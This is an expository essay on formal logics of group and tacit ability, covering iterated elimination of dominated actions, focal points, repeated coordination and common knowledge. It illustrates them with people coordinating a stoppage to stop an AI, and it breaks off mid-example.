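Hawke's proof uses a bisimulation, a way of pairing the states of one game with those of another. Paired states must agree on all basic facts. For every joint action a coalition has at a state in either game, it must also have one at the paired state whose possible results are all paired with possible results of the first action. Every formula of coalition logic then has the same truth value at paired states. Hawke gives such a pairing for these two games, but ((Ann, Ben))stop is true with one date and false with two, so no formula of coalition logic can mean the same thing.

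The effectivity functions in Pauly's theorem have the same limitation, since they do not record how many joint actions would produce a result or whether those actions are compatible. If two people are both needed, they have tacit ability when there is only one date, but not when there are more. A complete description of what every coalition can force would be the same in both cases.

### When there is someone outside the coalition

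So far, the coalition has included everyone with a real choice. Hawke found that his definition gives the wrong answer when Ann and Ben form a coalition and a third agent, Carl, is outside it. Each of the three has two actions, 0 and 1. Carl may try to defeat the coalition's goal, with these results:

| | Ben chooses 0 | Ben chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses 0** | Carl can defeat the goal | Carl can defeat the goal |
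| **Ann chooses 1** | Carl can defeat the goal | success, whatever Carl does |

It seems clear that Ann and Ben should both choose 1. If they do, they succeed whatever Carl does, but if either chooses 0, their success depends on Carl. Each can rely on the other to see this. However, 0 is not certain to fail, because Carl might choose the action that lets it succeed, so the definition removes no actions. As long as the other might choose 0, choosing 1 is not certain to succeed either, so by the definition Ann and Ben lack tacit ability.

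Hawke tentatively proposes a stricter rule for removing actions. It removes any action that a member knows cannot be part of a joint action that guarantees the goal whatever outsiders do. This also removes actions that could succeed only with an outsider's help. In this example, the rule removes 0 for both Ann and Ben, and 1 then becomes sure. Hawke notes that the revised definition agrees with the original in games with only two agents.

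The stoppage example with two dates can take the same form. Let Carl be an AI that can bring in replacement workers for the first date but not the second, and that must decide whether to do so without seeing what Ann and Ben pick. If both pick the first date, the AI may have brought in replacements, but if both pick the second, the stoppage succeeds whatever the AI does. The revised rule removes the first date and the option of picking neither, so both people pick the second date and stop the AI. When the AI was passive, the two dates were equally good and they could not do this without communicating. The AI's ability to interfere helps them by making the first date worse than the second, provided that this is common knowledge.

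### Groups that can talk only among themselves

Most large groups of people are neither silent nor in contact with everyone at once. Members of a union branch or an online forum can talk to one another without being able to reach the rest. Hawke proposes a further operator for such cases. Its coalition comes divided into subgroups, for example:

> ⟨⟨{{Ann, Ben}, {Carl}}⟩⟩φ

This means that Ann, Ben and Carl can force φ when Ann and Ben can talk to each other but neither can talk to Carl. The operator is the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ if everyone is in one subgroup, and it is meant to be the same as ((C))φ if each member is alone in a subgroup, so only the cases in between are new.

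To evaluate the formula, we treat each subgroup as a single player whose actions are the subgroup's joint actions. We remove the joint actions that the subgroup knows must defeat φ, then check whether some subgroup has a joint action that is sure to succeed against those that remain. Hawke writes this condition without the revision for outsiders. When each subgroup is one person, the condition therefore reduces to his simple definition and gives the wrong answer in the game with Carl outside the coalition. It presumably needs the same revision.

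That difficulty does not arise with a passive AI, and the operator gives informative results for ten people with a threshold of six. If six of them can talk to one another, they can force the stoppage by agreeing on a date, however many dates there are. If the ten are instead split into two groups of five that cannot talk to each other, they can still force it when there is only one date. The stoppage is impossible if all five members of a group pick no date, so each group can count on at least one person in the other to pick the date. If all five members of one group pick it, the total is then at least six.

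With two possible dates, the two groups of five can no longer force the outcome. Everyone in one group might pick the first date while everyone in the other picks the second, and neither group can rule this out. Each person can now communicate with four others and wants the same thing as all nine, but the two groups need to agree with each other and cannot communicate.

Hawke mentions one-way communication as a further case to study. He assumes throughout that talking takes no time, so a group that would need a month to reach agreement counts as fully connected.

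### What remains open for large groups

Hawke's main theorems are about games with two agents. His axioms are complete for those games, and he also uses two-agent games to prove that coalition logic cannot express tacit ability. Superadditivity and monotonicity also fail in any extension that agrees with his definition for two agents. But he gives no axioms for three or more agents and calls his revised definition tentative. He expects many subtle phenomena to appear in larger games.

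One of his own axioms, that adding members to a coalition never removes a tacit ability, holds in two-player games but fails with three agents. Suppose the AI that can cover the first date joins Ann and Ben's coalition and shares their goal of stopping it. The whole coalition can now guarantee success if both people pick the first date and the AI leaves it uncovered, so the revised rule no longer removes that date. Ann and Ben again have to choose between two dates, and the AI can't make up for a mismatch. The three together therefore have no tacit ability, although the pair had one against an AI that might resist. Liu and colleagues likewise note that in their logic, which repeatedly removes dominated actions, a coalition may lose a joint ability when it grows.

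The revised definition also gives a strange result for ten people who are all out of contact, even when there is only one date. They have a tacit ability to bring about a stoppage that requires all ten of them, but not one that requires only six. If the threshold is ten, picking no date is sure to defeat the goal, so everyone picks the date and the AI stops. If the threshold is six, picking no date remains an option for everyone, since the other nine may all pick the date. Nobody has a sure action, because one person who picks the date might be the only one who does. Under this definition, the group has the ability at thresholds of one and ten but at none in between.

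The result holds because minimal rationality rules out only actions that are certain to fail. A minimally rational person may not notice that picking the only date can never hurt and might supply the sixth stoppage. Hawke sketches a stronger ability for people who do notice such things and discard dominated actions, but he does not work out its logic. Later logics build on that stronger kind of reasoning for groups of any size. The most recent, in Jin, Liu and Xiong's *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities of Structured Strategies with Bounded Complexity* (2025), limits members to plans short enough for agents with limited memory to follow.

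## How far can shared reasoning replace communication?

Hawke's rule removes only actions that are certain to fail. Ghaderi and colleagues had earlier proposed a stronger test, for people who also discard dominated actions. An action is dominated if some alternative succeeds in every case where the action does, and in at least one case where the action fails. Discarding dominated actions leaves fewer combinations, which can make further actions dominated, so the members repeat the process until nobody has anything left to discard. The team is jointly able to achieve its goal if every remaining combination succeeds.

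In another of their examples, agent P again knows whether a certain statement is true, while agent Q does not know but sees what P does. First P and then Q decides whether to press a button. If the statement is true, they succeed as long as Q does not press. If it is false, they succeed if P does not press or if both of them do. When the statement is false, P can guarantee success by not pressing, so P discards every plan that involves pressing in that case. Q can work out that P will press only if the statement is true, so Q should never press. If P has pressed, the statement must be true, and Q succeeds by not pressing. If P has not pressed, Q's not pressing works whether the statement is true or false. The pair are sure to succeed, although Q may never learn whether the statement was true.

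Ghaderi and colleagues let each agent compare actions using private beliefs that may be false. The discussion below assumes that everyone knows the rules of the game.

### An elimination in two rounds

Liu and colleagues built this test into a modal logic called JAADL, short for Alternating-time Dynamic Logic with Joint Abilities. It extends alternating-time temporal logic with an operator that removes a coalition's dominated strategies for a given goal. If M(a) is the set of combinations of everyone else's strategies with which strategy a achieves the goal, then:

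> b dominates a if and only if M(a) ⊂ M(b)

The sign ⊂ means that M(b) contains everything in M(a) and something more. (Game theorists call this weak domination.)

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Ann can choose rock or scissors, Ben paper or scissors, and Carl rock or paper. Ann and Ben form a coalition, which succeeds if Ben's choice does not beat Ann's and Carl's does not beat Ben's. Carl is outside the coalition and may choose either of his actions, so the procedure keeps both.

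| Round | Action | Succeeds when the other two choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: rock | Ben scissors, Carl paper | discarded |
| 1 | Ann: scissors | Ben paper, Carl rock; Ben paper, Carl paper; Ben scissors, Carl paper | kept |
| 1 | Ben: paper | Ann scissors, Carl rock; Ann scissors, Carl paper | kept |
| 1 | Ben: scissors | Ann rock, Carl paper; Ann scissors, Carl paper | kept |
| 2 | Ben: paper | Ann scissors, Carl rock; Ann scissors, Carl paper | kept |
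| 2 | Ben: scissors | Ann scissors, Carl paper | discarded |

In the first round, neither of Ben's actions dominates the other, because only scissors works if Ann chooses rock. Once Ben takes into account that Ann has discarded rock, paper is better. Ann is left with scissors and Ben with paper, and they succeed whatever Carl does.

### Which thresholds can the people guarantee?

In the stoppage example, suppose again that the AI is passive, the threshold k is at most n, and all n people want the AI to stop. Picking no date is then dominated by picking any date. If enough other people have agreed on a date, one more pick does no harm, and if exactly k − 1 others have picked the same date, one more pick reaches the threshold and stops the AI. So everyone rules out picking no date.

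The m dates remain. If we swap the names of two dates, every case in which one of them succeeds becomes a case in which the other does. They succeed in equally many cases, so neither can dominate the other, and the elimination stops. The group is jointly able only if every way of spreading n people over m dates puts at least k on some date. The worst case is the most even spread, in which the fullest date has n/m people, rounded up. So the group is jointly able exactly when:

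> k ≤ ⌈n/m⌉

The brackets mean "rounded up to a whole number". With ten people and two dates, a threshold of five is guaranteed to be met, since at least one date must attract five or more people. A threshold of six is not, because they might split five and five. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this negative result. They show that a group has no joint ability if two conditions hold. The first is that no member has an action that is sure to succeed. The second is that, for every member, any two of their actions either succeed in exactly the same cases or each succeed in some case where the other fails.

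In coalition logic, the ten people have the power to stop the AI at any threshold up to ten, but with five dates they are jointly able to do so only up to a threshold of two. With five dates and a threshold of six, the group would need at least 26 people. For a large group, the threshold can be at most roughly the number of members divided by the number of dates, which is about 3 per cent of the members if there are thirty dates.

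Ruling out the option of picking no date improves the odds. With ten people, five dates and a threshold of six, the share of joint actions that stop the AI rises from 1.2 per cent to 3.2 per cent. If all n people must pick the same one of m dates and each picks at random, the first person can pick any date and each of the others has a 1/m chance of matching it, so the probability of success is m^−(n−1). For ten people and seven dates, that is one in 40,353,607. By contrast, ten people choosing at random between two dates reach a threshold of six about 75 per cent of the time. JAADL treats these two cases alike because success is not guaranteed in either.

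The test repairs the strange result that Hawke's definition gave for a single date. When m is 1, ⌈n/m⌉ is n, so the people are jointly able at every threshold from one to n. But Hawke's revised rule sometimes counts people as jointly able when this test does not. When the AI can bring in replacement workers for only the first of two dates, Hawke's rule lets Ann and Ben settle on the second. In JAADL, neither date dominates the other. If Ben picks the first date and the AI has left it uncovered, Ann succeeds by picking the first and fails by picking the second. Neither date is eliminated, so Ann and Ben are not jointly able. Hawke's answer seems better here, since Ann and Ben can guarantee success only by both picking the second date.

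### Rules that take options away

People can gain a joint ability by losing options. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two cars drive towards each other on a road with four lanes, and each can change lanes at every step. The drivers could avoid a crash in many ways, but they have no joint ability to do so because they have no way to know which one to use. If a traffic rule bars the first car from the fourth lane, the second can avoid a crash by staying in that lane throughout.

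A rule that leaves the ten people only one of two dates raises the threshold they can guarantee from five to ten. Even a partial restriction helps. If it cuts five dates to two, the guaranteed threshold rises from two to five. In JAADL, such a commitment is part of the formula that one evaluates. The logic can show that a rule would work, but it leaves open how people come to have the rule and to know that the others have it. (These ten people share a goal, so none of them gains by breaking it. Promises that people would gain by breaking are a separate problem.)

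The strategies in JAADL can depend on everything that has happened so far, in ways too complicated for a person to remember. SJAADL, a 2025 logic by Jin and colleagues, allows only strategies written as lists of instructions, each pairing a condition with permitted actions. The complexity of a strategy is the total length of its conditions, and every formula sets an upper limit on that complexity.

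Raising the limit on strategy complexity can create joint ability or destroy it. Jin and colleagues imagine two squirrels in opposite corners of a grid, with acorns in the other two corners. Both want each squirrel to get an acorn. The first can go east while the second goes west, or the first can go north while the second goes south, but if they follow different plans they may arrive at the same acorn. In one variant, raising the limit makes them jointly able because the first squirrel can now take a detour to a third acorn, which works with either of the second's plans. In another variant, a wall leaves them only one pair of simple plans, so they are jointly able at first. A higher limit destroys that ability by allowing a longer route around the wall, which gives them two pairs of plans to choose between again. Being able to think of more plans is a disadvantage if the extra plans are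 no better than the old ones and are incompatible with them.

Jin and colleagues also give algorithms that search for a rule to make a group jointly able. One algorithm looks for an "incoordination core", a pair of strategies for the same agent that each succeed in some case where the other fails, and then forbids part of one strategy. In the original grid, forbidding the first squirrel to go east when it sees no acorn is enough. The running time grows exponentially with the permitted length of the rule. Once someone finds such a rule, everyone in the group still has to learn of it.

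### What can rationality settle alone?

People with no rule in common may still recognise that some options are more sensible than others. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, ask which games people could be sure to win if they shared a goal but no customs. They call a principle purely rational if all ideally rational agents would follow it in every game of this kind. They do not define ideal rationality and argue for each principle separately.

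| Principle | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| Choose a sure winner if you have one, and otherwise avoid sure losers. | Somebody has a sure winner, or all the actions that are not sure losers work together. |
| Do the same, and expect everyone else to. | Somebody has a sure winner once everyone's sure losers are gone. |
| Choose an action at least as good as each of your others in every case. If you have none, avoid sure losers. | These choices always work together. |
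| Discard dominated actions repeatedly. | All the remaining combinations succeed. |
| Avoid options that you could not tell apart from others if mixing them up might mean failure. | All the remaining combinations succeed. |

Each of the first four principles solves every game that the previous one solves, and some others. The second is equivalent to the reasoning in Hawke's logic, and the fourth is the elimination that Ghaderi and colleagues use.

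Goranko and colleagues illustrate what the third principle adds with three robbers from a children's book. Casper has a crowbar, Jonathan a lantern and Jesper a ladder, and they want to steal a cake from a bakery. They need the crowbar and the ladder to get it through the front door, or the lantern and the ladder to get it through the basement. A policeman scatters them before they have agreed on a plan. None of them has a choice that is sure to win or sure to lose. But Casper's crowbar is useful only at the front door and Jonathan's lantern only in the basement, so each goes where his tool is useful. Jesper can take the ladder to either entrance and find the right partner there.

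Repeated elimination goes further. Suppose Ann and Ben can each stop work on one of three dates, and they succeed if Ben stops on the same date as Ann or on the date just before. Ann discards the first date because it works only if Ben also picks the first, while the second works if he picks the first or the second. Ben discards the third for a similar reason. The same reasoning then rules out Ann's third date and Ben's first, so both choose the second. With n dates, this takes n − 1 rounds. Liu and colleagues describe a version with an endless list of dates, in which elimination eventually removes every option.

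This reasoning works only if both people discard their options in the same order. Suppose Ann starts by removing her own first date, then removes everything that has become dominated for Ben. Ben is left with the second date, so Ann concludes that the second and third are equally good for her. If Ben does the same from his side, he concludes that the first and second are equally good for him. Ann may then pick the third and Ben the first, and they fail to coordinate. Goranko and colleagues argue that discarding all dominated actions at once is the most rational procedure. They are probably right, but two people who reason separately still need to use the same procedure.

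Their last principle uses symmetry. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet, either at a café or in one of two identical parks. Each park has two gates, but if they choose the same park, they will find each other whichever gates they use. No option dominates another. But any reason for Ann to choose one park is an equally good reason for Ben to choose the other. The café is the only place without a double, so they should both go there.

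If we take one park away, however, rationality no longer gives a clear answer. Ann might choose a gate to the remaining park because that works with two of Ben's three options, while the café works with only one. Or she might choose the café because it is the simplest way to meet. They meet only if both follow the same rule. Goranko and colleagues conclude that at least one of these rules is not purely rational and that arguably neither is. They find it very hard to say where pure rationality ends.

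In some games, however, shared reasoning alone provably cannot guarantee a win. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose the same one of two dates, and each follows a rule that ignores what the dates are called. Swapping the dates' names leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that permits one date must also permit the other. Ann and Ben may therefore each choose either date, and their choices may not match. Goranko and colleagues extend the proof to every game in which each winning combination can turn into a losing one when players replace their actions with structurally equivalent ones. The stoppage example is such a game for any threshold above ⌈n/m⌉.

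For all other games, a single rule works. It encodes each game as a string of binary digits and selects the first suitable combination. But nobody would arrive at this rule by reasoning alone, so people would have to agree on it in advance.

### Focal points

Real dates have names and a fixed order, and some are public holidays. People who cannot communicate may therefore notice that one date stands out and expect others to notice it too. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, and described informal surveys about it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, trying to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. Of the 42 who answered, 36 said heads. He asked others where they would meet somebody in New York if they had not arranged a place. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon as the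 time. When people could name any positive number, about two-fifths chose 1.

Schelling had no comparison group, so his figures do not show how many people would have given the same answers without trying to match anyone. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden supplied one in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked one group to give any answer, and another to try to match a partner. Asked to name any day of the year, about 6 per cent of the first group chose 25 December, compared with about 44 per cent of the second. The second group was evidently looking for a day that others would also choose, rather than writing down the first one that came to mind.

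In the stoppage example, how much an obvious date helps depends on how many people must choose the same one. Suppose ten people choose independently between two dates, and one stands out as strongly as heads did for Schelling's respondents. At least six will choose the same date more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they choose at random, but all ten will match only about 21 per cent of the time. If they can choose any day of the year, and each has a 44 per cent chance of picking the most obvious day, at least six will pick it about a quarter of the time, and all ten about three times in ten thousand.

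Shared reasoning can also fail because options may stand out in different ways. Among seven dates, the first is the earliest, the fourth is in the middle, and another might be a holiday. Each is a plausible focal point, so people who look for different features will pick different dates.

### Trying again after a failure

A failed attempt may help people coordinate if they can see that it failed and try again. Suppose two people have to choose the same date from three identical ones. If they miss, each has used a different date, and both can pick the remaining one in the second round. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* (2020), extend this to any odd number of dates. If the players avoid every date that either has already used, the number of rounds they need is at most half the number of dates, rounded up. For seven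 dates, this is four rounds.

With an even number of dates, no rule that ignores their names can guarantee a match. Two people with two dates can keep swapping choices, like pedestrians who repeatedly step to the same side to let each other pass. They are still likely to match soon if each picks a date at random and, after a failure, tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat their own choice or switch to the other's. This gives them an even chance of matching in each later round. With m dates, the average number of rounds is 3 − 2/m, which is always below three. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) works out the best possible guaranteed and average times for two players in games of this kind.

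For larger groups, the time depends on what people can see. Suppose ten people must all choose the same one of seven dates, and everyone knows who is the most senior. If they can see everybody's choices, they need only two rounds, because the others can copy the most senior person. If they can see only those who picked the same date as they did, the most senior person can keep her date while the others try each one until they find her, which takes at most seven rounds. If they can see only their own choices, the method that Goranko and colleagues describe goes through every combination the other nine could choose, which takes 40,353,607 rounds in the worst case.

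People can also coordinate without a leader by joining the largest group. With ten people, two dates and a threshold of six, this fails after everyone has picked a date only if they split five and five, which leaves no largest group to join. If one person loses patience before the others and switches, the other date reaches six. But if one person from each side switches at the same moment, the split remains even.

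All these methods assume that people can observe a failed stoppage and are able to repeat it. Most also assume that everyone uses the same method. Goranko and colleagues describe three people who want to meet in one of two places. With only two places, at least two of the people will be together in the first round. If anyone with company stays and anyone alone moves, all three will be together in the second round. It would work equally well if the pair moved and the person alone stayed. But if the pair follow the second rule and the other person follows the first, they switch places and miss each other.

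*Can we Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) objects to several arguments that rational individuals will learn to coordinate without help. It argues that these arguments depend on assumptions that already include a convention.

### A guarantee or a good chance?

Philosophers disagree about whether a focal point gives rational people a solution or only improves their odds. David Gauthier defended the first view in *Coordination* (1975). He proposed that people can redescribe their problem as a choice between seeking the option that stands out and ignoring it. If both people seek it, they are certain to match. If either ignores it and picks at random from the m options, their chance of matching is 1/m. The redescribed game has a single best outcome, and Gauthier thought rational people would aim for it.

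Margaret Gilbert argues in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) that rational people will not necessarily reach an outcome even if they all prefer it. Ann has a reason to choose the option that stands out only if she expects Ben to choose it, and Ben is in the same position. Gilbert argues that neither a successful precedent nor common knowledge that everyone has adopted the same personal principle removes this problem. She suggests that people may need the kind of commitment that agreements create.

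One way to escape the circle is for players to jointly choose the combination of actions that is best for them collectively, as the legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson suggested. Ann then asks what she and Ben should do together, and does her part. This gives a clear answer when one combination is best, but not when several dates are equally good. Ann and Ben would then still need to see the same date as special, and to know this about each other.

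The surveys support the more modest view. If 36 of 42 people choose heads, a partner is likely but not certain to choose it too. Under Hawke's logic and JAADL, this is not an ability, because both require a guarantee. But in ordinary speech, we say that a basketball player is able to score free throws even though she sometimes misses. By that looser standard, ten people choosing between two dates, one of them a strong focal point, are able to bring about a stoppage that needs six of them, but it would be odd to say they are able to bring about one that needs all ten.

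## What if members know different things?

So far, the ten people in the stoppage example have known everything about their situation except what the others would do. Most real groups also lack information about the world. They may not know whether an AI is dangerous or which dates it has prepared for. Standard alternating-time temporal logic covers only agents with perfect information about the current state, and *Constructive Knowledge* points out that such agents are rare.

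People who don't know which date the others will pick need a shared plan, but a plan may not be enough if they don't know which date would work, because they need information about the world. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) isolates the problem of missing information about the world by assuming that a planner has fixed everyone's strategy in advance and that all the players know it. The players can still fail to coordinate, because the plan tells each player what to do based on what she has observed, and her partners may not know what that was.

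### A plan that works but that nobody can identify

*On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, by Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, starts from an example that the computer scientist Robert Moore published in 1985. A safe sets off an alarm if anybody dials a wrong number. An agent without the combination knows that some plan would open the safe, because one of the numbers must be right, but we would not say that he is able to open it. He is able to if the combination is on a piece of paper that he can pick up and read.

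The stoppage example can take the same form. Suppose the stoppage could happen on either of two dates. The AI has already arranged replacement workers for one of them, and only the AI knows which.

| | Everyone picks the first date | Everyone picks the second date |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI has covered the first date** | AI runs | AI stops |
| **The AI has covered the second date** | AI stops | AI runs |

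One of the two plans works in each row, so ⟨⟨People⟩⟩stop is true. The formula was false when the AI chose which date to cover at the same moment as the people picked theirs. The people are no better off now, since they know just as little about the AI's choice. The formula is now true only because coalition logic evaluates it at the actual state, which now includes the AI's choice.

As with the converse of regularity, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let s stand for any state that the people cannot rule out, and a for any of their joint actions:

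> They know that some plan works: ∀s ∃a : a stops the AI at s
>
> There is a plan that they know works: ∃a ∀s : a stops the AI at s

In the table, the first line is true and the second is false.

To exclude plans that depend on information an agent lacks, logicians require strategies to be uniform. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. If h and h′ are two possible histories of events so far, σ_i is agent i's strategy, and ~_i means "agent i cannot tell these apart", the condition is:

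> if h ~_i h′, then σ_i(h) = σ_i(h′)

"Pick whichever date the AI has left uncovered" is not a uniform strategy for someone who doesn't know which date that is. "Pick the first date" is uniform, and it succeeds if everyone follows it and the AI happens to have covered the second, but nobody could have known that it would succeed. Duijf and Broersen (2016) discuss this difference between following a successful uniform strategy and knowing that it will succeed in *Representing Strategies*. For an agent to know this, the strategy must also succeed from every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

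### Who has to know that the plan works?

For a group, it matters whose ignorance counts. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange the possibilities from weakest to strongest:

| State of knowledge | What it means for the fact that a plan works |
|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | The members would know it if they pooled everything they know. |
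| Somebody knows | At least one member knows it. |
| Everyone knows | Each member knows it, but may not know that the others do. |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. |

Halpern and Moses use a well-known puzzle to show why the difference between the last two rows matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both keep answering no. If he had first announced that at least one of them was muddy, both would still have said no the first time. But Alice would then have realised that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have said yes. Bob would have reasoned the same way, and both would have said yes the second time. Both children already knew what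 the father announced, but until he announced it, neither knew that the other knew it. Telling each child without the other noticing would not have helped.

A plan can also fail even when everyone knows that it would work. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) describes two people, here called Ann and Ben, who want to meet. It is three o'clock Greenwich time, and Ann can go to the meeting place now or wait an hour. Ben can go at three or at four, local time.

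| Where and when they are | What makes them meet |
|---|---|
| Paris in winter | Ann goes now and Ben goes at four. |
| London in winter | Ann goes now and Ben goes at three, or Ann waits and Ben goes at four. |
| London in summer | Ann goes now and Ben goes at four. |

In winter, Ann cannot tell whether they are in Paris or London. In London, Ben cannot tell whether it is winter or summer. Suppose they are in Paris in winter, and the plan is for Ann to go now and for Ben to go at four in Paris or at three in London. Ben knows they are in Paris, so he knows the plan works. Ann also knows it works, because it would work in either city. But if they are in London, she is relying on Ben to go at three, and he would not know whether it was summer, when going at three would fail. If he went at four instead, Ann should have waited. So she has no good reason to expect him to follow the plan.

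Belardinelli and colleagues compare three readings of "the group has a strategy". On the objective reading, the strategy must succeed from the actual state. On the subjective reading, it must succeed from every state that some member cannot rule out, so every member knows that it works. On the common-knowledge reading, it must also succeed from every state that some member thinks another member might consider possible, and so on. In the example of Paris in winter, Ann and Ben have a strategy on the first two readings but not on the third. The third reading gives the most sensible answer here, although it is very demanding for a large group.

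### Pooling knowledge before acting

The weakest condition in the table can be enough if members talk before they act. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) illustrates this with a shell game. A shuffler hides a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where it goes but cannot choose a shell, and the other can choose but did not see. Neither can win alone, but they can win together if the first tells the second where the ball is. If both had to know in advance which choice would win, the pair would count as unable to win.

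In a second version, the guesser who sees the ball also chooses the shell, and the other does nothing. The first can win alone. But if a coalition can force an outcome only when all its members know that their plan works, the two guessers together cannot force a win, because the idle one doesn't know where the ball is. This requirement violates coalition monotonicity, the principle that a coalition can force whatever any smaller coalition within it can.

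Every new member brings their own uncertainty. If everyone has to know that the plan works, it must succeed in every state that at least one member cannot rule out. Adding a member can enlarge this set but never shrink it. The same is true if the plan's success must be common knowledge, because a new member can add links to the chains of what people think others might consider possible. If members pool their knowledge, the plan has to work only in the states that none of them can rule out, and a new member can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

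Jiang and colleagues prove that superadditivity also holds under pooling. If coalitions B and C each have a plan that works in every state their own members cannot jointly rule out, both plans still work when the coalitions pool their knowledge, because together they can rule out every state that either could alone. If the coalitions have no common member, they can carry out both plans at once. Regularity also holds under pooling.

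These results restore the familiar laws of coalition logic by assuming that members can pool what they know, which a dispersed group cannot do. People who can tell one another everything they know can usually also settle on a date. Even with a channel of communication, the person with the crucial fact has to mention it and the others have to believe it.

### Knowing only one's own part

Duijf and Broersen ask what a uniform strategy for a group is. Formally, it is a list of uniform strategies, one for each member. Each member needs to know only their own part. If ten people each receive a sealed envelope with the same date inside, they can all stop work on that date without knowing what the other envelopes contain.

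This is more than distributed knowledge of the strategy but less than everyone knowing it. If Ann knows only Ben's part and Ben knows only Ann's, the knowledge is distributed. They could reconstruct the whole strategy by talking, but until they do, neither knows what to do. Duijf and Broersen mention that a leader, a headquarters committee or a consulting company might identify the right strategy for a group. The members then rely on this organiser to know the right strategy, and the envelopes work if the organiser chose well and the members follow the instructions.

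However, more knowledge is not always better. Ghaderi and colleagues imagine a safe with two locks, A and B, which two agents, P and Q, must open in that order. They take alternate turns, two each, with P going first. On each turn an agent can look up a combination or press a lock's button, and neither sees what the other does. Suppose it is common knowledge that P knows neither combination and Q knows both. In one good plan, P looks up the combination of A and then opens it, while Q makes a pointless look-up and then opens B. In another, P spends both turns looking things up while Q opens both locks. If P follows the first plan and Q the second, P presses the button for A after Q has already opened it, which sets off the alarm. If P follows the second plan and Q the first, nobody opens A. If Q knew neither combination, only the first plan would be sure to work.

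### The coordinated attack theorem

In computer scientists' usual version of the two generals story, neither general wants to attack alone. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but the enemy may capture him. A doesn't know whether his message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation.

Halpern and Moses prove that this never ends in an attack. Suppose neither general attacks if no message arrives, and their procedure guarantees that neither ever attacks alone. Then neither ever attacks, however many messages arrive. The proof uses induction on the number of messages that arrive:

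1. If no messages arrive, neither general attacks.
2. Suppose neither attacks when k or fewer messages arrive, and consider a case in which k + 1 arrive. The sender of the last one cannot tell whether it arrived. For all he knows, it went astray and only k arrived, in which case he would not attack. So he doesn't attack in this case either.
3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other doesn't attack.

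Each confirmation that arrives adds to what the generals know. After the first message, B knows that A wants to attack. After the first confirmation, A knows that B knows, and after the next, B knows that A knows that B knows. But a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which consists of infinitely many of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove, more generally, that if messages may fail to arrive, exchanging them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so anyway. Berwanger and Mathew construct games in which players reach any chosen finite level of knowledge about each other's knowledge and still cannot safely take the winning action.

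The theorem applies to the stoppage example only if a failed stoppage does harm. If it does none, a person who has heard of a date can pick it. But suppose ten people insist on a procedure that guarantees that either at least six of them stop work or nobody does. If at least six stop, suppose the last message to arrive had been lost. Only its recipient could have acted differently, so at least five people would still have stopped, and the guarantee then requires at least six. Repeating this argument for each remaining message shows that at least six people would have stopped even if no message had arrived. So if they had no plan to stop without messages, no number of messages can lead them to stop.

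### What is enough in practice?

People do coordinate, often because their messages are more reliable than the generals' messenger. Suppose everyone knows that a letter always arrives within a week, and the letter states the day it was sent. If everyone shares a calendar, the letter's contents become common knowledge a week after that day. Halpern and Moses's example of two robots shows why the date matters. The robots' messages always arrive, either at once or after a short delay. If a message doesn't state when it was sent, each further level of "the first knows that the second knows" takes another delay, and the robots never reach common knowledge.

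Others can settle for looser coordination. If everyone receives a broadcast within a few seconds of one another, they can also act within a few seconds of one another. *Common knowledge revisited* notes that for many purposes this is practically as good as perfect coordination. If delivery is certain but may take any length of time, people can still ensure that everyone acts eventually. Neither approach helps the generals, because their messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that no procedure under which a general might attack can guarantee even that the other will eventually follow.

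The generals can still make a lone attack very unlikely. Suppose A decides to attack at dawn and sends 20 messengers, each with an independent one-in-two chance of getting through, and B attacks if any of them arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then about one in a million. If a messenger arrives, B is certain that both will attack, and A is more than 99.9999 per cent sure. Economists call this common p-belief, meaning that everyone thinks the attack at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Monderer and Samet analysed the idea in 1989, and *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) uses it in place of common knowledge. It is probably the right standard for most groups, since few people demand certainty before they join a strike.

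Strictly speaking, even the father's announcement does not create common knowledge, because the children can't be sure they all understood it at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses argue that people can safely act as though they had common knowledge if nothing they later observe could contradict that assumption.

### What false beliefs do

In the cases so far, people have lacked information but have not believed anything false. *Epistemic JAADL* (Liu, Liang and Liu, 2023) extends JAADL to groups whose members may be wrong about the world. Members still repeatedly discard dominated strategies, but each now discards those she believes are dominated, given what she believes the others have kept.

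In one of their examples, two robots want to move a carriage to position 1 in a single step. Each can push or wait. They push with equal force in opposite directions, so the carriage doesn't move if both push or both wait.

| Where the carriage is | How it ends up at position 1 |
|---|---|
| Position 0 | Robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits. |
| Position 1 | Both push or both wait. |
| Position 2 | Robot 1 waits and robot 2 pushes. |

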